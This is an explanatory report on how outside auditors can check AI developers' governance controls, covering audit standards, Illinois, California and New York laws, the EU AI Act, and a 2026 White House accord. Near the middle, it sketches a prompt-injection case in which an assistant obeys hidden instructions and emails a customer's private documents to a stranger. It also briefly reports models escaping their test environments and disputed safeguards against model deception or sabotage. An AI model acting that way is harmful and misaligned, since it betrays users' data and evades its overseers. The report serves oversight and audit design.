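# Auditing AI governance: what lets outside inspectors check a company's internal controls, and what documents cannot prove

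## What a governance audit is and what it has to establish

A governance audit examines whether a company has the controls and decision procedures it claims to have, whether they suit their purpose, and whether staff follow them. Accountants already examine the financial controls of listed companies in this way. The practice is new for AI developers, whose claims concern who may release a model, which tests come first, and what happens after a warning. Most of the evidence for or against these claims is inside the company.

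Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six US developers have agreed, under a voluntary White House accord, to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The developers' own deadline for having minimum control standards in place is a month later, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In Illinois, the largest developers must have an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028, according to the law firm Cooley.

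Suppose a developer states on its website, "We release no model until we have tested its safeguards." Safeguards are measures that keep a model from helping with harms such as cyberattacks, for example by training it to refuse or filtering its output. To check the claim, an outsider would need to know whether a minor update counts as a new model, whether "release" includes giving the model to the company's own engineers, what the test consisted of, and what score would have stopped the release. The outsider would then need records of every release in some period, since a company could truthfully report nine tested releases and omit an untested tenth. Someone other than the company would have to examine those records. Even then, the outsider would want some reason to think that the test could have exposed a bad safeguard.

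### The parties and their terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from accounting. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for auditors from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers examinations of anything other than past financial information. Such an examination involves three parties. The responsible party, here the AI company, answers for what is being examined. The practitioner, or inspector, examines it. The intended users are the people the inspector expects to rely on the report.

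*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the most advanced developers, lists AI users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need audit reports. These people can seldom check a developer's claims because many details are confidential for good reason and take expertise to interpret. They also have reason not to take the company's word, since the managers who decide whether a model is too risky to release stand to gain from releasing it. Brundage and colleagues warn of pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. A company's internal auditors can find faults, but Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, note that outsiders rarely see the results and do not regard internal audits as independent.

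In a direct engagement, the inspector measures the company's conduct. In an attestation engagement, the company measures its own conduct and usually publishes the result ("all our releases passed"). The inspector then concludes whether that statement is free of material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to the people relying on it. A misstatement can be deliberate or accidental, and the IAASB includes omissions, so failing to mention an untested tenth release could count as one.

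An internal control is a rule, check or technical barrier inside a company that is meant to prevent or catch a specified failure. A rule that the head of safety must approve each release is a control, and so is deployment software that blocks any model without a test record. The US Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, uses the term more broadly. Its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) defines internal control as the whole process through which an organisation's oversight body, managers and staff try to make sure it meets its objectives. Individual controls are the policies and procedures within that process.

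The inspector compares what the company did with a stated requirement, called the audit criterion. Audit evidence is anything the inspector relies on for a conclusion, including documents, logs, interviews, observation and the inspector's own tests. A large amount of evidence can still be weak, as with ten thousand log entries that any engineer could have edited.

A control can fail in its design or in its operation. *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of US-listed companies, draws this distinction for controls over financial reporting, but it also applies to AI. A control's design is effective if the control would prevent or catch the failure when competent people with the necessary authority carry it out as prescribed. Its operation is effective if such people did carry it out as prescribed throughout the period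 under examination. A rule that test results must reach the head of safety the day after a release is badly designed, because the results arrive too late to prevent the release. A rule that the head of safety must approve the results beforehand is better, but it fails in operation if a deputy with no power to stop the release approves them instead.

How sure the inspector has to be depends on the grade of assurance, which a reader cannot tell from the word "audited" alone. Reasonable assurance is the higher grade. The inspector reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for instance that the company did test its safeguards before each release. For limited assurance, the inspector does less work, accepts a higher risk of error, and reports only whether anything they found suggests that the company's statement is materially wrong. The difference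 in effort can be large. Under the IAASB's rules, an inspector seeking reasonable assurance has to evaluate the design of the relevant controls and establish that the company put them into practice, and asking the responsible staff is not enough. For limited assurance, the corresponding duty is only to consider the process the company used to prepare its statement.

### Existence, adherence and safety

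People who ask whether a company's safety procedures "work" may be asking whether the procedures exist, whether staff followed them, or whether the resulting system is safe. The example of Larkfield, a fictional developer, shows how much the answers can differ.

Larkfield's written release rule requires the safety team to test each model before release by sending it 400 requests for help with weapons, cyberattacks and similar harms. The model passes if it refuses at least 396 of them, or 99%. Engineers can publish the model only after the head of safety signs the result. Larkfield released six models last year. An inspector finds the rule and six signed results dated before the six releases, confirms from the deployment logs that there were no other releases, and repeats the tests with the same outcome. The procedure exists, and the staff followed it every time.

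If a determined user tries 100 different harmful requests on one of those models, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, which may well make matters worse because a user who finds one phrasing that works can reuse it and pass it on. If all 400 test requests were single messages in English, the results reveal little about requests in other languages, or about a harmful task that someone splits into a dozen innocent-looking steps. The rule also does not cover theft of the model or its use inside Larkfield before release, so the inspector will find no breach of it in either case.

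A good inspector would catch part of this by testing the control's design. If the control is meant to stop determined misusers, a 99% pass mark on single attempts does not achieve that purpose, and the inspector can report this without finding any lapse by the staff. Testing design effectiveness therefore takes an audit partway from checking adherence to establishing safety, but only to the extent that the company's stated objectives cover safety. GAO lists unsuitable objectives, human error, collusion, and managers who override controls among the reasons why even well-designed and well-run controls give no absolute assurance. An auditor may also have no settled method for answering the scientific question of whether 400 test requests predict how a model will behave when millions of people use it. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes AI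 systems as evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

The absence of harm also doesn't show that the controls worked. Larkfield might skip the test for one release and do no harm because the model happened to be sound, but the inspector should still report the skipped test. The PCAOB treats controls over financial reporting the same way. It judges the severity of a weakness by whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a misstatement, not by whether one has occurred.

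The questions of existence and adherence still matter. Larkfield's case for the safety of its models rests partly on the test results, and that part fails if nobody ran the tests. An audit can establish that someone ran them, though this leaves open whether the tests were enough.

### Evaluations, certificates and inspections

A model evaluation measures what a model does, for example how often it refuses harmful requests. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation more widely, as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations running them. They use "verification" for confirming a specific claim and "assessment" for work that involves evaluation, verification or both. They define an audit as a systematic assessment by a qualified party, and the audits they propose would go beyond a governance audit by also covering the company's models.

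They argue that inspectors should look beyond the model because risk arises from the interaction of software, computing hardware and governance practices, and because a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. They call it an abstraction error to judge the whole company from a test of one part. Larkfield's model might refuse all 400 requests while a fault in the deployment software lets any engineer publish an untested successor. Testing the model would not reveal that fault. A governance audit still needs evaluations, since controls often require them, and the inspector may have to repeat some of them.

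Certification is a yes-or-no decision on whether something, usually a product, meets fixed requirements. Under the EU's AI Act, notified bodies (independent organisations that member states designate) examine the technical documentation and development procedures behind certain high-risk systems, such as biometric ones, and decide whether they comply with the Act. Verma and colleagues treat this work as a form of external audit, so the two categories overlap. The main difference is that a buyer learns from a certificate that a system met the requirements, while an audit report can include details such as that a control worked for five releases out of six, and what went wrong with the other.

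Both kinds of conclusion can become outdated. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company adjusts the model or the software around it, or as people start to use the model differently. They propose that each finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse when those no longer hold.

A regulator's inspection rests on public authority. For example, Verma and colleagues describe China's interim measures on generative AI, which provide for government-authorised inspections. An auditor generally works under a contract, often with the company being audited, and cannot seize records or impose fines. The auditor's main power is to withhold an opinion. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor must disclaim an opinion or withdraw if the company has restricted the auditor's work.

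### What makes a company auditable

Even a skilled and honest inspector cannot reach a conclusion if the company has left nothing to examine. Verma and colleagues define auditability as the capacity of AI systems to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout their life. They distinguish it from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which means making its decisions understandable to people. A company could publish a great deal about a model and still keep no record of who approved it. An inspector can also establish that every release went through the required test even if nobody understands why the model answers as it does. Verma and colleagues include in auditability what other scholars call reviewability, which means having established processes for documentation and access to logs that show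 the context in which people built and used a system.

Their definition applies mainly to the AI system, though it includes the processes behind it. A governance audit examines the company's controls, so auditability here means that a competent outsider can reach a supported conclusion about those controls. Excellent records make a company highly auditable even if its controls are poor and the conclusion is damning. A careful company that writes nothing down is not highly auditable. Verma and colleagues cite Power's description of auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". Critics object that companies can meet the demand to be auditable with paperwork instead of safety work.

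The IAASB requires practitioners to check several preconditions before they accept an engagement, among them suitable criteria, suitable roles for the parties, obtainable evidence and independence. Adapted to an AI company, and with two additions that the pace and informality of AI development make necessary, the conditions are these:

1. The criteria are testable. Two competent inspectors looking at the same release should agree on whether it met them. Larkfield's 396 refusals out of 400 would pass this condition, whatever its other faults, and "appropriate testing" would not. The IAASB also asks that criteria be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and that the report's users can see them.

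2. Named people hold defined roles. The IAASB is concerned with the parties to the engagement, but the point extends to the company's staff. To test a control, an auditor has to establish whether the person performing it had the authority and competence to do so, which is impossible if nobody can say who was able to stop a release.

3. One consistent set of procedures applies. If Larkfield's research group and its product group released models under different rules, a sample of product releases would reveal nothing about the research group.

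4. The company retains the evidence. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers, often working on several projects at once, tend to regard documentation as time-consuming and optional. A test that nobody recorded may have taken place, but an outsider cannot distinguish it from one that did not.

5. The inspector has access to what the company does not publish. Brundage and colleagues list model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff, in proportion to the audit's scope and the confidence it should give.

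6. The inspector is independent of the company, and competent. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and the industry.

When a precondition is missing and the company cannot supply it, the IAASB tells the inspector to decline the work as an assurance engagement, unless the law requires the inspector to accept it. If the law does require it, the inspector may not claim in the report that the work met the standard.

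## Turning promises into requirements that can be tested

Before examining records, an inspector has to decide which criteria to judge the company's conduct against. For an AI developer, these can come from a statute, a technical standard, or the company's own safety framework, meaning its published rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and decisions.

No company can rewrite a statute, but legislators seldom know enough about future models to set a test or a pass mark, so they tend to leave both to the developer. Technical standards have experienced certifiers, but the main standard for AI covers how an organisation manages its work and sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. A safety framework can name specific tests and thresholds, though the company that writes it can choose tests that its models will pass and can change the tests later.

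Three US states have passed laws that require large developers to follow their own frameworks, which makes a company's promises legally binding. If the promises are vague, an auditor may have nothing definite to hold the company to.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the only one of the three laws that requires an audit. The state Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's bill record, *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July, despite what *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as strong opposition from the Trump administration to state regulation of AI developers.

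The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Later fine-tuning of the same model counts towards the 10²⁶. A company with a very capable model and revenues of $400 million has no audit duty, and neither does one that reaches the same capability without exceeding 10²⁶ operations.

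The Act addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition applies only if the model does so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Hiring discrimination and a long series of small frauds fall outside the definition, so a company could handle them badly and still receive a clean report.

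From 1 January 2028, a large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that covers ten topics. The topics include how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it reviews both before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The company must also describe the governance practices that ensure all this happens.

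The auditor must assess compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires more than the framework. Developers must also publish a report with each new model and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor therefore has to compare what the company tells the public with what it does. Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, but the duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor would examine incident handling only where the framework makes commitments about it.

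The report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", and describe and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has designated senior people to carry out the requirements and given them the power to do so. This assessment matters most for a governance audit, because it gives the auditor a reason to judge how a control is designed as well as whether staff followed it.

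The Illinois General Assembly did not define substantial compliance. It required audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but did not specify a standard or a level of assurance. One auditor might give reasonable assurance and another only limited assurance, and each could argue that the work met the Act. Readers will have to look for the level of assurance in the description of methods that the report must include.

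The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies or notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

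The attorney general can seek a fine for each violation, capped at $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Violations include failing to have an audit, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow one's own framework. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and the largest developers earn many times more, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent. The attorney general would also have to prove the underlying breach in court, because a critical audit report is not itself a violation.

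The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later. A company that first crosses the revenue or computing threshold after that has 90 days before its audit duty starts. It must then retain an auditor every year, though the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. Because a company's duty to follow its framework begins on the same day as its duty to be audited, an auditor who starts early in 2028 will find little conduct to examine under Illinois law. Developers can also comply through a federal law or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent, but only if it requires independent audits.

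### California and New York: the same promises without an auditor

The ten topics come from SB 53, which California's legislature passed in 2025. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core of that law, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but does not require an audit. An earlier version of the bill would have required audits starting in 2030. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of that requirement among several changes that responded to the bill's opponents, along with an increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The law still requires developers to report "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in assessing each new model, but a developer that used none could comply by reporting that.

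New York's version, the RAISE Act, became law in December 2025. The governor signed an amended text on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It does not require audits either, but its wording differs from California's in ways that matter to anyone looking for criteria. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the corresponding New York section, the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

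A framework might contain the sentence "We take a risk-based approach to deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards." This arguably describes an approach, so it might satisfy California. It would be harder to defend as a detailed account of how the company handles the decision, which is what New York requires. Illinois provides for an auditor but kept California's verb, while New York has the more demanding text but no auditor.

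New York's requirements could also become more specific without new legislation. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can make rules, including further reporting requirements. It is unclear whether the office will use this power to define what counts as detail.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
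|---|---|---|---|
| Framework must describe | how the developer "approaches" ten topics | "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | how it "approaches" the same ten |
| Independent audit | none | none | every year from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
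| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later |

All three states can fine a company for breaking its own framework. California's penalty provision is reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025). Auditors should take details such as penalties and thresholds from the enacted text. For example, Levi and colleagues give New York's threshold for catastrophic risk as 100 people, but the amended law sets it at more than 50, as in the other two states.

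California's lawmakers wanted reporting to be "mandatory, standardized, and objective", according to the bill's findings (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Yet each company sets its own thresholds, so two companies could comply with quite different ideas of what makes a model dangerous. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends the general design, in which companies, which have much of the expertise, devise the practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. The paper argues that AI changes so quickly that fixed rules could entrench bad policy. It lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. Its argument is a good reason to keep test methods out of a statute, but a weaker reason to accept a framework without them, since a company can revise its framework at any time by publishing the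 new version and a justification within 30 days.

### Management standards and European law

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews through which an organisation directs its AI work. An outside certifier can examine the system and issue a certificate. The standard requires assigned responsibilities and documented procedures, which are much of what makes a company auditable, so a company that has gone through certification will probably be easier to audit.

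The certificate provides less evidence about how dangerous any particular model is. The organisation decides which of its activities the management system covers and which controls to use. It lists those controls in a "statement of applicability", which also gives its reasons for leaving out any of the standard's reference controls. Larkfield, the fictional developer from the previous section, could obtain a certificate for its customer-service product while leaving its most capable research model out of scope. Anyone relying on the certificate needs to see the scope and the statement of applicability.

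The EU's AI Act has a similar requirement with legal force. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to have a quality management system with written policies, procedures and instructions. The article lists thirteen elements, including the tests to run before, during and after development and their frequency, procedures for reporting serious incidents, record-keeping, and an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff. A provider with no testing schedule would breach Article 17, but one with an undemanding schedule might not.

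The Act has two procedures for checking such a system before it goes on the market. Under Annex VI, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation and declares that they comply. Under Annex VII, a notified body examines both, can ask for more evidence or further tests, and returns for periodic audits. Providers of biometric systems may choose Annex VI only if they have fully applied European standards or specifications recognised under the Act; otherwise they must go to a notified body. For the other uses on the Act's main list, including hiring, education and credit, providers assess themselves, so a company can meet the EU's requirements for a hiring system without an outsider examining its controls in advance.

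The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. An inspector has to use the text in force during the audited period, because a duty that did not yet apply cannot serve as a legal criterion. A company may still volunteer to meet it early.

Separate provisions cover general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives their developers a way to show compliance. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, signatories commit to write a safety framework, follow it, and report each model's risks to the EU's AI Office. The code describes what belongs in a framework in more detail than the state laws do, but like them, it lets the developer define which level of risk is acceptable.

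### How specific the frameworks are

All these regimes rely on documents that the companies write. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. The governance criteria include whether the company has an internal audit function and whether it uses external auditors.

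The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to put a number on the risk they would tolerate, to specify the capability at which they would pause development, or to search systematically for risks they had not thought of. The percentages depend on the researchers' choice of criteria, and a company may do more than it publishes. Whatever the exact scores, the missing thresholds are a practical problem for auditors, because an inspector cannot find that a company should have paused and didn't if the company never stated when it would pause.

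Ambiguous wording can cause as much trouble as missing wording. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model, meaning deceptive behavior or sabotage by the model itself, and that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing it without them. OpenAI denied this. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the safeguards for models that combine high cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had shown that ability.

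Both sides agreed on the cybersecurity rating but disagreed about what triggers the safeguards. An auditor could have confirmed every other fact about the release without resolving that disagreement. Releasing the model without the safeguards was a deviation if high cybersecurity capability alone triggers them, but may not have been if the trigger also requires autonomy. The second reading would also require an autonomy test with a pass mark, because otherwise the trigger would depend on what the company believes about its model. The correct reading matters legally because a company that misread its own framework would still have failed to follow it. California excuses a false statement about a framework if the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but that exception is written for statements.

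An auditor can prevent some of these disputes by asking the company, at the start of the engagement, to write down how it interprets each unclear rule. An interpretation dated before a model's test results deserves more weight than one that appears once the model is ready for release. If the company refuses, the auditor may have to decline the work, because the IAASB makes suitable criteria a precondition. The developer would then lack an audit that the Illinois law requires, which gives companies at least one reason to write more precise rules.

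### What the audit has to cover

Precise criteria are of little use if the inspector applies them to the wrong thing. An inspector who judges a whole company from a test of one part makes what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. This error is easy to make when a company has one famous product and many less visible systems.

Internal models are the most obvious omission. A developer's engineers may use a model for months before the public does, often with fewer safeguards. The three state laws partly address this by requiring frameworks to cover risks from internal use and companies to send the state regular summaries of their assessments. But a company doesn't have to publish a report on a new model until it deploys the model, which the laws define as making it available to a third party. An auditor who listed models from these reports would miss every model that had stayed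 inside the company. The computing threshold creates another gap, since a small model trained to imitate a large one might fall below it but still have some of the same capabilities.

Changes after the audit are harder to deal with. A model's behavior depends on the instructions it runs under, the tools it can use and the filters around it, and engineers can alter all of these in an afternoon without retraining the model. The state laws require a new report for a "substantially modified" model but let each developer set its own test for what is substantial. If Larkfield decided that only retraining counted, it could connect an audited model to the internet without triggering a new assessment. The EU's Annex VII is stricter, requiring the provider to tell the notified body about planned changes that could affect compliance.

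Systems that are safe on their own can also become unsafe together. Suppose Larkfield has an assistant that reads a customer's private documents but cannot send anything out, and another tool that sends emails on request but cannot access private documents. Each passes its own test. If a product team connects the two, a stranger could send the customer a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant may follow them and use the email tool to send the documents to the stranger. Both test reports would be accurate, but neither would cover this risk, because nobody tested the two systems together.

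Auditing everything would be slow and expensive, and few companies could afford to repeat it after every change. A narrower audit is defensible if the report states which models, versions and connections the inspector examined, so that readers do not assume the audit covered the rest. The company's rules can also require a new test whenever a specified kind of change occurs.

### Rewriting Larkfield's rule

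Larkfield's staff have a release procedure with 400 test requests and a pass mark, but its published framework contains only the sentence "We test dangerous models before release." In Illinois, an auditor would have to start from the published sentence, which doesn't define "test" or "release." Because the sentence covers only dangerous models, Larkfield could skip the test by assuming a model is safe, even though the test should determine whether it is. A test on an early version six months ago would count as "before release," and "we" doesn't specify who does the testing.

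A version that an outsider could check might read as follows:

1. This rule applies each time Larkfield is about to give anyone outside the training team, including its own staff, access to a new or retrained model, or to an existing model with changed instructions, tools, filters or connections to other systems.
2. The safety team sends the current set of 400 harmful requests to the exact version that those people will use. The version passes if it refuses at least 396.
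3. The head of safety approves or refuses access. When the head of safety is away, a deputy whom the chief executive has named in advance decides, with the same power to refuse.
4. The safety team completes the test no more than 14 days before access begins, and the head of safety or the deputy signs the decision before access begins.
5. The safety team records the version's identifier, the requests and answers, the score, the decision and the time of signing, in a log that product staff cannot edit.
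6. Only the chief executive may allow access without a pass. The chief executive must give written reasons beforehand, set an end date no more than 30 days away, and inform the board within two working days.

The first clause replaces the word "dangerous" with events that leave traces in Larkfield's software. It will produce far more tests than the six releases of the previous year, and engineers may reasonably object that correcting a spelling mistake in a model's instructions should not require 400 requests and a signature. Larkfield could respond by listing exempt changes, which an auditor can check, but an exemption for "minor" changes would bring back the problem with "dangerous".

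The exception clause is useful because most companies will at some point want to depart from a rule, for instance to release an urgent security fix. If no exceptions were permitted, staff would have to break the rule or pretend that it did not apply. The clause also lets an auditor distinguish a departure that the chief executive approved and reported from one that nobody admitted to. A large number of approved exceptions would also be worth reporting, even if each followed the procedure.

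The rewritten rule keeps the old pass mark, which is still too low to stop a persistent user, but an inspector can now see the number and challenge it. Suppose an engineer gives an approved model access to customers' files, and nobody runs the test. Under the old sentence, Larkfield could reply that the model was not dangerous and that this was not a release. Under the new rule, the change requires a test, so if the log shows neither a matching test nor an exception, the inspector can record a deviation.

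## Giving named people responsibility, under one set of procedures

Under Larkfield's rewritten rule, the head of safety approves or refuses each release. Suppose an inspector opens the record for one release and finds a passing score, a date, and the signature "Safety Team". The inspector cannot tell whether the head of safety saw the score, whether a junior engineer signed, or whether anyone could have refused the release. To conclude that the control worked, the inspector has to trace the decision to a person and find a document from before the decision that authorized that person to make it. What the person knew at the time and who could have overruled them also matter.

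Shared responsibility makes decisions hard to trace and failures more likely. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, describes how gaps in risk management can arise when nobody is assigned a risk, when two teams each assume the other is managing it, or when the person responsible lacks the time or expertise. At Larkfield, the safety team might assume that the security team watches for staff misusing unreleased models, while the security team treats anything a model does as a safety matter. Each team's records would still look complete. Schuett found no public data on how many AI incidents come from such gaps, so the argument rests on plausibility and the experience of other industries.

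Banks have a lot of experience with unclear responsibility. APRA (2018), Australia's banking regulator, published an inquiry into Commonwealth Bank of Australia that described risks as "neither clearly understood nor owned" and senior leaders as slow to recognise them. In Britain, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers sheltered behind an "accountability firewall", according to UK Parliament's *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good*. Parliament then made individual senior managers answerable for defined parts of a bank. The chair of its Treasury Committee described the aim as "somebody carrying the can for particular decisions".

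A person named as responsible for a decision needs power over it. If Larkfield's founder can release a model by messaging "ship it", the head of safety's signature only identifies someone to blame afterwards.

### The three lines

Many companies divide these duties using the "three lines model" of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association. The lines are roles that people perform at the same time, and one team can have more than one role.

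People in first-line roles make the product and manage its risks. At Larkfield, these are the engineers who build and publish models and the managers above them. Schuett would give the lowest level of responsibility to each project's research lead and the highest to a single executive, because splitting responsibility between executives can weaken it.

People in second-line roles advise, monitor and challenge the first line. The head of safety seems to have a second-line role, but also decides whether to release each model. Schuett counts a legal team as first line if it is responsible for ensuring compliance and as second line if it only advises. By the same reasoning, the head of safety's release decision is first-line work, and someone else should monitor it. Larkfield could have a chief risk officer review the scores, refusals and exceptions every month. Even this officer would not be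 fully independent, since the IIA regards second-line work as part of management, no matter whom the officer reports to.

Internal auditors, the third line, examine the work of the first two lines and report to the board. The board hires and fires their chief, approves their plan and budget, and can meet them without management present. Internal auditors don't give assurance on anything they run or have recently run, so if Larkfield's internal auditor helped design the 400-request test, someone else would have to audit it. The IIA revised the model in July 2026. Its *Statements of Position* introduces the new version, which requires safeguards when the chief auditor takes on second-line duties.

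The board decides how much risk the company will accept and holds management to it. Most of its outside members work part-time and depend on what executives tell them, so Schuett argues they need an independent ally inside the company. Board members can also do things no auditor can, such as replacing a chief executive who repeatedly puts profit before safety.

### Whether the model works

Schuett argues that the model exposes gaps between teams, finds procedures that "look good on paper, but do not work in practice", and gives the board information that executives have not filtered. The second line is the weak point. Its staff are often close to the people who earn the profits, may lack the skill to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what the first line shows them. Critics also say that several layers of checking give a false sense of security, because each layer can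 rely on the others.

*The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) proposed adding a fourth line of supervisors and external auditors. RENFORCE Blog (2016) similarly favoured making both groups an inherent part of a bank's system of controls. This might improve the flow of information, but an auditor who is part of the system can hardly judge it as an outsider.

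In practice, the boundaries between the lines are often unclear. Soin, Varoutsa and Taylor, in *Blurred lines*, interviewed 19 people in financial services and found that organisations interpreted the model differently. Many front-line staff said they had managed risk before the model was introduced.

There is little evidence that the model reduces risk. In a 2015 survey that Schuett cites, 75% of internal audit professionals who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but he found no high-quality study of its effect on risk. The closest evidence covers only internal audit. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though perceived risk can fall while actual risk stays the same.

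An inspector should therefore give little credit for an organisation chart with three lines on it. The model is also too loose to serve as an audit criterion. Morrison (2026), in *Society Submits Comment Letter on Draft Update to the Three Lines Model*, reports that an association of corporate governance professionals urged the IIA to keep it conceptual and avoid anything companies might read as prescriptive. The inspector can instead test whether the person who checks a control is different from the person who runs it, and whether the checker can report a failure to someone the operator does not control.

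### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump that divides duties in a similar way. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signing followed a series of incidents in which models from three of the companies reached outside their test environments.

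The accord has four layers, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. These controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Second, each company must "empower an internal team" to make sure the controls work and any problems are fixed. The third layer is an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and the fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three.

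Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding", but it creates no regulatory requirements and refers only vaguely to later laws. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

The September text had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed the following deadlines with the administration's AI task force, as Stan lists them:

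| By | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

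A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it has any standards for the auditor to apply. The accord also doesn't define a frontier model, a minimum standard or independence, or set a level of assurance. It doesn't require anyone to publish the auditor's findings, and it states no penalty for missing a deadline.

The words "auditor or evaluator" allow a company to hire a firm that tests models and never looks at who approved them. The December wording makes this more likely. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", whereas the September text referred to assessing whether the controls work.

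The second layer has a different problem, because one team both checks the controls and makes sure that problems get fixed. If its members design the repairs themselves, they will later check their own work, which the IIA's rules for internal auditors are meant to prevent. The accord's reference to "internal and external auditors" suggests that this team is supposed to be the internal auditor, but the published wording does not specify who hires or can dismiss its leader.

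September reports list xAI among the parties, while the December statement lists SpaceX. An auditor would have to establish which company's board made the promise and which company's committee will meet in January.

### Internal audit at an AI developer

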